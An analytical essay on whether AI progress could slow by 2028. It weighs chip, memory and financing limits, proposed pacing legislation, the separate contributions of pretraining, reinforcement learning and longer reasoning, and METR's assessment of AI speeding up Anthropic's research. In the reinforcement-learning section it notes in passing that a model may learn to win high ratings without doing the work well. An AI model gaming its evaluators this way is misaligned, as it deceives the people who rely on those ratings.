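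Chips are the tighter limit. An AI chip needs advanced logic to do the calculations, high-bandwidth memory to supply the data, and advanced packaging to join the two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that the shortage moved from packaging in late 2024 and early 2025 to memory. All three major memory suppliers are effectively sold out, and Epoch expects the shortage to last through 2027. Logic has been easier to get. Epoch estimates that four US chip designers used over 90 percent of the world's packaging and memory supply in 2025 but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic. They could therefore get more logic by outbidding phone and computer makers. This will become harder as new AI chips move to the most advanced production lines.

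Money can't quickly fix a shortage of chip factories. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, published by Epoch AI in September 2025, estimates that a new cutting-edge chip plant takes four to five years to build, and that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year between the decision to invest and the finished model. On that estimate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, rather than around 2030 as the trend implied. Epoch is more optimistic on its current dashboard, reporting that companies can build gigawatt sites in about two years and that the growth trends appear likely to continue through 2030.

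AI developers also have to divide their chips between training and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve it grows 3.4-fold. The demand figure is a rough proxy, but the price of renting AI chips did rise about 30 percent in early 2026. A developer that uses more of its chips to serve customers has fewer for research, although the customers' payments help it buy more later.

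### What slower compute growth would do to the time horizon

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models METR's time horizon as a function of training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Developers improve those algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. In this model, a compute slowdown therefore slows both the growth of training runs and the discovery of ways to make them more efficient.

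Both the horizon and OpenAI's compute grew at roughly steady rates up to 2025. Under the model's assumptions, the two growth rates must then be proportional:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months doubles 3.3 times a year. If a developer's compute quadruples each year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, the compute doubles twice a year, so each doubling of compute goes with 1.67 doublings of the horizon. At that ratio, if compute growth fell to one doubling a year, the horizon would double every 7.2 months. If compute growth slowed this way at the start of 2028, a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 would reach about 1,550 hours by December 2028, instead of 4,900.

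By the same equation, keeping the horizon below a month of work through 2028 would require compute growth to slow immediately to 1.5-fold a year, so that the horizon doubles only once a year. Flat spending would eventually slow growth to that rate, but by the earlier calculation, compute would still double in the first year after spending levels off.

For their own forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's internal spending projections, which The Information had reported in September 2025. In those projections compute stays near its trend until about 2028 and then slows. The resulting delays are measured against the old seven-month trend:

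| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50 percent success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50 percent success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80 percent success | 7 years |

The slowdown would delay harder milestones more, because more of the progress toward them would come after it begins. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for diminishing returns to training compute, their estimate of the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven.

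Those dates have already proved too late, because models reached a horizon of about a work week in November 2026, roughly a year earlier than even the seven-month trend implied. The timing of the slowdown still matters. If compute stays near its trend until 2028, a shortage will have little effect on capability before then, but it could reduce it by the end of that year. In the example above, halving compute growth at the start of 2028 leaves the horizon that December at about a third of what it would otherwise have been.

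### Does compute really set the pace?

Whitfill and colleagues tested only one part of the model, the step from training compute to the horizon, on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of several sizes that use the same algorithms. Ten times the training compute multiplied the horizon by about 2.8, with a similar slope in both families. The gains leveled off somewhat among the largest models. They don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

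The assumption that compute limits the discovery of better algorithms is much more open to dispute, because researchers matter too. In a version of the model that includes OpenAI's human staff, which had been growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. The result therefore seems robust, but only if research labor grows at the pace of human hiring. With the same parameters, research labor would have to grow six- to sevenfold a year to offset a fall in annual compute growth from fourfold to twofold. No company could hire that fast, but AI systems that do research might supply the difference.

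Recent evidence from Anthropic suggests that AI progress is not strictly proportional to growth in training compute. According to Globaia's summary, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the company's recent speedup and attributed about 80 percent of the speedup to AI's help with research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that fully automated research might keep accelerating even with no new hardware, though it calls the need for compute the best objection to that view.

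Compute still matters because AI systems that do research, and the experiments they run, need chips. The equation is useful for estimating how much a compute slowdown would reduce capability gains if everything else stayed the same, but research feedback could offset some of that reduction.

### Who pays for the expansion

Hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centers, pay for most of the construction. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows their capital spending rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026. According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026), Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These four companies and Oracle have promised more than $3 trillion in future spending, according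 to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

Vanguard's figures also show that analysts expect spending to plateau, at about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion a year through 2030. If they are right, most of the growth in compute after 2027 will have to come from better chips. But their forecasts have been far too low before. Between January and July 2026, the consensus forecast for that year rose from about $485 billion to $730 billion, according to The Next Web (2026).

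Spending has been growing much faster than the cash that pays for it. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the five companies' capital spending was rising 70 percent a year and their operating cash flow only 23 percent. On those trends, total spending would exceed cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet's spending would exceed its cash flow in early 2027 and Meta's later that year, but The Next Web reported in October that both already had negative free cash flow. The companies remain profitable because accounting rules spread the cost of a data center over years, but they need outside money to keep expanding. FactSet (2026) describes them turning to debt, new shares and large leases.

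AI developers depend even more on future growth. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026), citing a securities filing, reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from about 144 percent to 47 percent. The company had an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss of $23.3 billion was mostly an accounting charge. It also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, around 13 times its annualized revenue.

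Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending for the quarter at nearly $10 billion and finds that it has been growing fourfold a year. Revenue growth of 47 percent a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year, is enough to keep up. If revenue growth fell below about 41 percent a quarter and compute spending stayed on trend, spending would grow faster than revenue.

Investors have nevertheless been willing to lend. Epoch AI's latest view, in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), is that financing is unlikely to be the binding constraint in the near term. Together with the memory shortage, this suggests that chip supply will be the main limit through 2027. Epoch studied nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion. In the largest deal, lenders committed $34.5 billion to buy Google-designed chips, which Anthropic will lease. Broadcom, which helps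 supply the chips, agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75 percent interest, and the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5 percent. Google similarly backs the loans for five data centers.

The deals show that money was available in early 2026, but also how much lenders relied on Broadcom and Google as guarantors. Both companies sell to the AI industry, so a general collapse in AI demand would weaken them along with the borrower. Smaller firms may already find it harder to raise money. The Information called capital the primary bottleneck when it introduced a panel with executives from the cloud companies Nebius and CoreWeave.

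The Bank of England's November 2026 Financial Stability Report called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The Bank warned that links between companies could spread stress from one to others, though it was not predicting a crash. It also considered share prices "stretched" on some measures. The largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers, were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds during the year. Much of what they owe is hard to see from outside, because hyperscalers have yet to record $822 billion of future lease payments on their balance sheets, by the count of PIMCO, a bond investor.

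A loss of funding would probably stop new construction first. Owners would have little reason to shut existing sites, since Epoch estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion to build but only $0.9 billion a year to operate. Half-finished sites are more exposed because their lenders may not have released all the money. Anthropic's lenders, for example, release theirs in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives. Because large sites take about two years to build, a funding crisis in 2027 would reduce the compute available in 2029 more than in 2028. Research could suffer sooner, because a developer short of cash might move chips from experiments to serving paying customers. A crash would also eliminate jobs, whatever happened to AI capability.

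### Slowing down on purpose

Developers might also slow down by choice or by law, even with plenty of chips and money. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported his call.

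*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The wait of two or three months would have a modest effect on the trend. If a much stronger model appeared every six months and all progress stopped during the wait, each cycle would last eight or nine months, and the horizon's doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to between 4.8 and 5.4. The real effect should be smaller, because people and older models would keep working. Halving compute growth would slow the horizon's growth more than the wait would. A government with the power to block training could slow progress far more than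 the wait, depending on how often it used that power.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in the US Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which could delay public releases while developers kept training better models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even a law passed in January 2027 would have little effect before the middle of 2028.

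Opposition comes from several sides. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the established companies, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Trump said in early November that guardrails were acceptable if they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). Later that month, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026). Safety advocates objected that a bill Anthropic had circulated privately was too weak. Under that bill, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

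A voluntary agreement among the companies would not require Congress to act, but it could break competition law. Chatbot subscribers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks.

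## What pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning each contribute

Capability gains could slow even while compute keeps growing, if each additional chip added less capability than the last. The returns to pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference need not fall at the same time. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later o3. They predicted text about equally well after pretraining, but GPT-4o scored 127 on the ECI and o3 scored 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, but inference compute also contributed, because o3 reasons at length before it answers.

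### Pretraining and the loss curve

Pretraining improves a model's predictions of the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers measure the result as loss, also known as log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words, and the tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". Loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the tokens in a text:

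loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 50 percent has a loss of 0.69. At 60 percent, the loss is 0.51, so a lower loss means better predictions.

Scaling laws describe how loss falls as training compute grows. In a simple version, it approaches a floor along a power curve:

loss = floor + a × compute^(−b)

If the exponent b were 0.05, ten times the compute would remove 11 percent of the gap between the loss and its floor, and another tenfold increase would remove 11 percent of what remained. Compute therefore has to grow exponentially to keep loss falling at a steady pace, unless developers find better methods or data.

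Pretraining progress may depend more on better data than on better model designs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used tens of thousands of times less compute than GPT-3 did in 2020, so the balance could differ for frontier models. If it doesn't, difficulty finding or making good new data could slow pretraining progress, even at a company with plenty of chips.

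### The 2026 break in OpenAI's loss

Companies rarely publish their loss figures, but OpenAI's chief scientist did so in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), arguing that other training methods mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining creates. The figures cover 13 base models (models that have only been pretrained), going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data.

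Pretraining loss was nearly flat for years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 was little better by this measure than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between must have come after pretraining. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), two straight lines fitted to the data show loss falling by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward. The new rate is about seven times the old one, though other ways of fitting the trend give anything from four to ten.

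Some of the change could come from how OpenAI measured it. The company acknowledges that its test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact. One of his concerns is that newer models train on more code and so predict code better without being more capable in general. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* offers some evidence against this. Among 19 downloadable models, those with low loss on code also had low loss on web text and other writing. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, which might distort comparisons with GPT-4 but can hardly explain a break two years later.

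We can be more confident that the faster fall is real than that it will last. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw argues that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. If gw is right, OpenAI applied a backlog of improvements and unused compute to its models within a few months, and the curve will flatten once that backlog is used up.

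Anthropic's figures give this explanation some support. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4, includes the company's loss curve. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less distinct, perhaps partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was flat. A company with no lost ground to recover would show this kind of milder change. The two companies used different test data, so their loss levels are not directly comparable. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute, which would help show whether OpenAI got more from each unit of compute or used more compute.

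The ECI shows no break in early 2026, and neither does METR's own capability index. According to Techkoll, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich suggested on December 5 that this may be because models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before answering, an ability that can improve while loss barely changes. Models can write at length on both indexes, so OpenAI's models may have gained mainly from this ability in the years when loss was flat and more from pretraining since. METR published the idea as a research note, which gets less review than its reports, and calls it only a possible explanation.

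If the explanation is right, loss alone is not enough to confirm or rule out a plateau. Pretraining contributed more in 2026, yet overall capability did not grow faster, so something else may have been contributing less, which would be a concern for 2027.

### Why reinforcement learning needs answers it can check

In reinforcement learning, the model tries each problem many times, and a program or a judge scores every attempt. Developers use much of their compute on these attempts. According to Techkoll, Kaplan writes that large-scale reinforcement learning produced big capability gains with almost no change in loss.

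Ivanov estimated how much progress does not depend on loss by fitting a linear equation that predicts a model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and other work after pretraining would therefore account for about 52 percent of the pace, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the same share held for the frontier and for time horizons, a complete halt in pretraining progress would lengthen the doubling time of time horizons from 3.6 months to about seven. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' models.

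Mathematics and coding suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check an answer against the correct one or run a program against tests. Each check takes little time or compute, so a model can learn from millions of attempts. Someone who chooses a new research direction may wait months to find out whether it was a good one, as Newsroom America notes, and even then people may disagree. Developers can ask human experts or another model to judge such work, but people are slow, and the model being trained may learn to get high ratings without doing the job well. Long tasks are also harder to learn from, even when a computer can check the result, because an attempt at a week-long project uses far more compute than an attempt at a ten-minute one and may still yield only a single pass or fail.

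In METR's November tests of judgment, models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, objects that models can be worse at a task and still be improving at it quickly. Todd finds rapid progress on nearly every kind of task, including those that are hard to check, and estimates that the hard-to-check tasks lag by a couple of years. Todd argues that checkability is a matter of degree and that skills learned on easily checked tasks partly carry over to others. Todd concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

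METR's results on judgment are compatible with Todd's argument, because a single round of tests can show a gap but not whether it is closing. Todd's argument weakens the case for a general plateau. But a two-year lag would still matter to employers, because AI in 2028 would handle judgment-heavy work only about as well as it handled easily checked work in 2026.

### Was the boost from reinforcement learning a one-time gain?

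In early 2026, some forecasters argued that the rapid progress since 2024 could not last, because developers had been increasing the share of training compute used for reinforcement learning from small to large, which they can do only once.

Suppose total training compute grows fivefold a year, and the share for reinforcement learning rises from 1 to 50 percent over two years. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 1,250-fold, or about 35-fold a year. After that, the share can at most double, so compute for reinforcement learning will soon grow only as fast as the total, at fivefold a year. If each tenfold increase in this compute adds the same amount of capability, the yearly contribution of reinforcement learning falls by about 55 percent. Models would keep their earlier gains. If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months for two years instead of every seven months, they would end up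 about nine times as long, and would keep growing from there at the slower pace.

Forecasters who made this argument expected the slowdown to begin in 2026 and the seven-month pace to return fully in 2027. Starting from 12 hours in February, the horizon would have reached about 29 hours by November at the seven-month pace and about 68 at the fast pace. It actually reached roughly 40 hours, but the February estimate is too uncertain for this to show whether progress slowed. METR's trend across models still showed the fast pace in November, so no slowdown was visible in 2026.

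The argument could still be right about individual companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, looks at each company's best ECI scores separately. Each company's pace of progress roughly doubled once and then held steady, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused both changes, Anthropic's late start kept the frontier moving quickly in 2026, after OpenAI's boost was over. There may be no other company of that size left to do this in 2027. However, METR attributes most of Anthropic's speedup to AI's help with research, which would not run out in the same way.

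Even for 2024, the evidence cannot separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of longer reasoning. Epoch AI dates a 90 percent acceleration in the ECI to April 2024 and a 40 percent acceleration in METR's time horizon to October. It also notes that, over the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, and models began to write out their reasoning and used more compute for each answer.

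### Longer reasoning and the cost of each task

Ord has argued that most of the recent gains came from this growth in inference compute. A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its customers, but it pays for inference on every task. If he is right, most of those gains also made models more expensive to use. Progress would then slow toward its pre-2024 pace once customers refused to pay more or developers ran short of chips.

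Ryan Greenblatt disagrees in Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*. Higher spending per task isn't necessarily a problem if the tasks are also getting longer. A model uses more compute on a 40-hour project than on a one-hour bug fix, just as a person would charge more for the project. A reader's comment on the post proposes checking whether inference costs on METR's tasks double faster than the time horizon. If they don't, the cost of replacing an hour of human work is not rising.

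AI cost very little to run in 2026, at least for routine coding. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's coding tools could do a one-hour task for $0.30, compared with $30 for a person. Claude Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which Todd takes as a sign that the model was about five times larger. If so, the higher price came from pretraining a bigger model, not from longer reasoning.

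These figures leave a lot of room for costs to rise. If Ord is right that inference costs double every 2.4 months while the horizon doubles every 3.6, the cost per hour of human work replaced would double every 7.2 months. A model that started at 1 percent of human cost would take four years to cost as much as a person. Starting at 5 percent, which is Todd's $0.30 multiplied by five, it would take about two years and seven months, which is late 2028 counting from spring 2026.

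The true cost is higher than $0.30 because failed attempts and checking the results also cost money. An agent that succeeds half the time needs two attempts per success on average, which doubles the running cost. Tasks at the edge of a model's ability probably cost even more. Even so, running costs alone are unlikely to stop progress before 2028 on work where AI is this much cheaper than people. A shortage of chips could limit longer reasoning sooner.

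### What could slow by 2028, and the early signs

Overall progress need not slow when one source of gains weakens. From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's pretraining barely improved while its models' overall progress sped up. Developers can also move compute to whatever works best. According to Lorica, Anthropic has warned that a limit on pretraining would give laboratories a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning. A marked slowdown by 2028 would therefore probably require at least two sources to weaken at about the same time.

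Reinforcement learning is the most likely of the three to weaken, because its share of compute cannot keep rising. If it did, progress at a fixed loss would fall clearly below the 6.9 points a year that Ivanov measured. Scores on hard mathematics and coding tests would also stop rising faster than scores in other subjects, although the same thing would happen if models had nearly mastered those tests.

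Gains from pretraining could slow in 2027 if OpenAI has mostly been catching up. A slowdown would show up first in the pretraining loss, which developers can measure before reinforcement learning begins and months before a release. OpenAI's loss curve had not flattened by November 2026, when an unreleased internal model had a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders will see later loss figures only if the companies keep publishing them.

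Inference costs are more likely to limit who can afford the best results than to stop those results from improving. This would show up as the cost per task doubling faster than the time horizon. New records would then come from settings that few customers pay for, and employers could see a plateau while test scores kept rising.

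## Whether AI speeds up its own development

If today's training methods start to produce smaller gains, developers will need new methods, and AI systems now do part of the research to find them. This help could keep capability growing, but its effect could also fade because each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last.

### When feedback compounds and when it fades

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, starts from a standard equation in the economics of innovation:

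growth rate of A = δ × R^λ / A^β

Here A is the level of AI technology, R is the amount of research, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Developers can make each discovery only once, and they have already made some of the easy ones, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

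AI does some of the research, so R rises along with A. This feedback makes progress compound if R^λ rises faster than A^β, because each improvement then speeds up research more than it raises the difficulty of finding the next one. If R^λ rises more slowly, progress fades.

Suppose the first doubling of A takes 12 months, and each further doubling needs twice as much research as the one before. If each doubling also makes research 2.5 times as fast, the second takes 12 × 2 / 2.5 = 9.6 months. If it makes research only 1.6 times as fast, the second takes 15 months.

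| Doubling of A | Research 2.5 times as fast each time | Research twice as fast each time | Research 1.6 times as fast each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9.6 | 12 | 15 |
| Third | 7.7 | 12 | 18.8 |
| Fourth | 6.1 | 12 | 23.4 |
| Fifth | 4.9 | 12 | 29.3 |
| All five | 40 | 60 | 98 |

If the 2.5-fold column continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into 60 months. Some limit that the equation leaves out would end the acceleration before then.

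All three columns assume a fixed number of chips and human researchers, so progress need not plateau if the feedback fades. In the 1.6-fold column, if hiring and new chips made research another 1.25 times as fast with each doubling, every doubling would take 12 months. Progress would slow only if the added chips and staff sped up research by less than that.

Tadepalli finds that AI progress can compound without more chips or staff only if capability and efficiency both improve quickly enough. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the amount of research it does per unit of compute on those tasks. If only efficiency improved, the tasks AI can't do would hold back everything else, just as no number of first-year students can replace a leading researcher. Improving capability alone would only spread the same chips over more tasks.

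Tadepalli calculates one return for capability and one for efficiency, and progress compounds if both are above 1. The return would be about 1.3 in the 2.5-fold column above and 0.7 in the 1.6-fold column. Data on recent AI progress give a return of 3.45 for capability, with a 95 percent interval of 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations that varied all the uncertain inputs, progress compounded 49 percent of the time. The speed of efficiency gains mattered most. Progress compounded in 85 percent of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency gains and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

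The 49 percent figure may be too high as a forecast because the model leaves out the compute developers need for experiments and training. The model also describes what eventually happens, without giving a date. The recent speedup in time horizons does little to raise the figure, because time horizons are Tadepalli's measure of capability, and efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of the simulations.

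### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence of AI speeding up its own development comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

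METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the ECI, which includes models the company never released. Progress on this index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was from March 2024 to October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

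The interval understates the uncertainty because, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains, it covers only the possible error in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate dropped to 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

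Most of the METR team still settled on a doubling, at least for well-specified tasks, because they had also seen evidence they could not publish. Having ruled out faster growth in training compute, METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup by October 2026, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. At that share, AI alone would have raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times the old rate if the total speedup is 1.9 times, or about 1.3 times if it is 1.4.

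People still direct the research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon be able to.

Readers cannot verify much of this. Anthropic redacted measures of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speedup. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

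Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, a private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. But Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI.

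### A faster trend or a single jump

A single large model could produce a similar rise in scores without any feedback. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026, scored far above the company's earlier models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that release, suggests that Mythos may belong to a new tier of larger models. If Mythos used more compute than the trend implied, progress might slow again once compute returned to trend.

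The public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos reasonably well, with the same pace of improvement before and after it. Mowshowitz accepts this possibility but argues that the unreleased models rule it out, because their scores kept rising along the steeper line. METR also found that the unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a one-time jump.

AI models' scores on METR's graph may have both jumped and started rising faster. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph with a jump at Mythos and found that scores afterward rose 1.63 times as fast as before. Starting the faster trend ten weeks later, to give researchers time to learn to use the new model, raised that to 1.69. dprkay suspects that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice the old rate. With so few models and such large margins of error, several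 explanations fit the data, and dprkay acknowledges that the change could be noise.

Hiring may also have contributed. Two of the 11 researchers METR quotes named hiring as the largest factor or one of the two largest, by dprkay's count.

Another possible cause is that Anthropic started large-scale reinforcement learning late, as nostalgebraist suspects. Reasoning models had already doubled the pace of progress in 2024, so if AI's help with research had doubled it again, the frontier would now be moving four times as fast as it did before reasoning models. nostalgebraist points out that it isn't. Nobody credits AI agents with OpenAI's speedup in 2024, because they weren't good enough at the time, so a similar speedup at Anthropic a year later may have happened without them too.

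This fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. It is harder to reconcile with METR's judgment that AI was the main cause by October 2026, but the evidence for that is redacted. If Anthropic sped up because it started late on reinforcement learning, its pace in 2027 should stay at the new, higher level, whereas strong research feedback should increase it further.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

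Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day as they had from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Writing code is also only part of research, since someone still has to choose the experiments, interpret the results and discuss them with colleagues.

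METR's Thomas Kwa estimated how much more research the extra code represents. The simplest version treats research as a product of coding and everything else:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Kwa puts β, the share of time researchers spent coding before AI, at one half. If code output rises eightfold and AI doesn't help with anything else, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

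That figure depends on how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. If it couldn't at all, research output could never more than double, because the other half of the work would still take as long as before. But researchers would then have had no use for eight times as much code, so code output could not have risen eightfold. Kwa uses this to narrow the estimate, which stays between about 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions between the two extremes.

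The estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 after allowing for AI helping more with unimportant code than with important code. It could fall further if AI also makes code longer. In a METR experiment in early 2025, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If the same were true at Anthropic, the eightfold rise would be 4.4-fold after adjusting for length, and research output per person would have roughly doubled. Researchers also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for viewing test results, which adds many lines but little research.

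Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with it. The estimate could be too low, because it assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI made the rest of the work 1.3 times as productive, the simple estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

Employees' own estimates are much higher. In a March 2026 survey at Anthropic, the median answer was that AI had raised output fourfold. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a literal fourfold gain would mean AI was as useful as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passes, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research thought this very unlikely. By October, staff answering informal Slack polls put the gain from the best internal model at about 12 times. METR treats these polls as very loose evidence, and people can misjudge even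 the direction of the effect. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower.

Cotra reaches a similarly high number by working backward from METR's finding. If training compute and better algorithms each used to provide half of the growth in capability, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If experiments and people matter equally in finding those algorithms, the researchers' work must speed up ninefold, the square of three. Cotra's range at this stage is four to nine. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speedup must keep growing to hold the new pace, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten.

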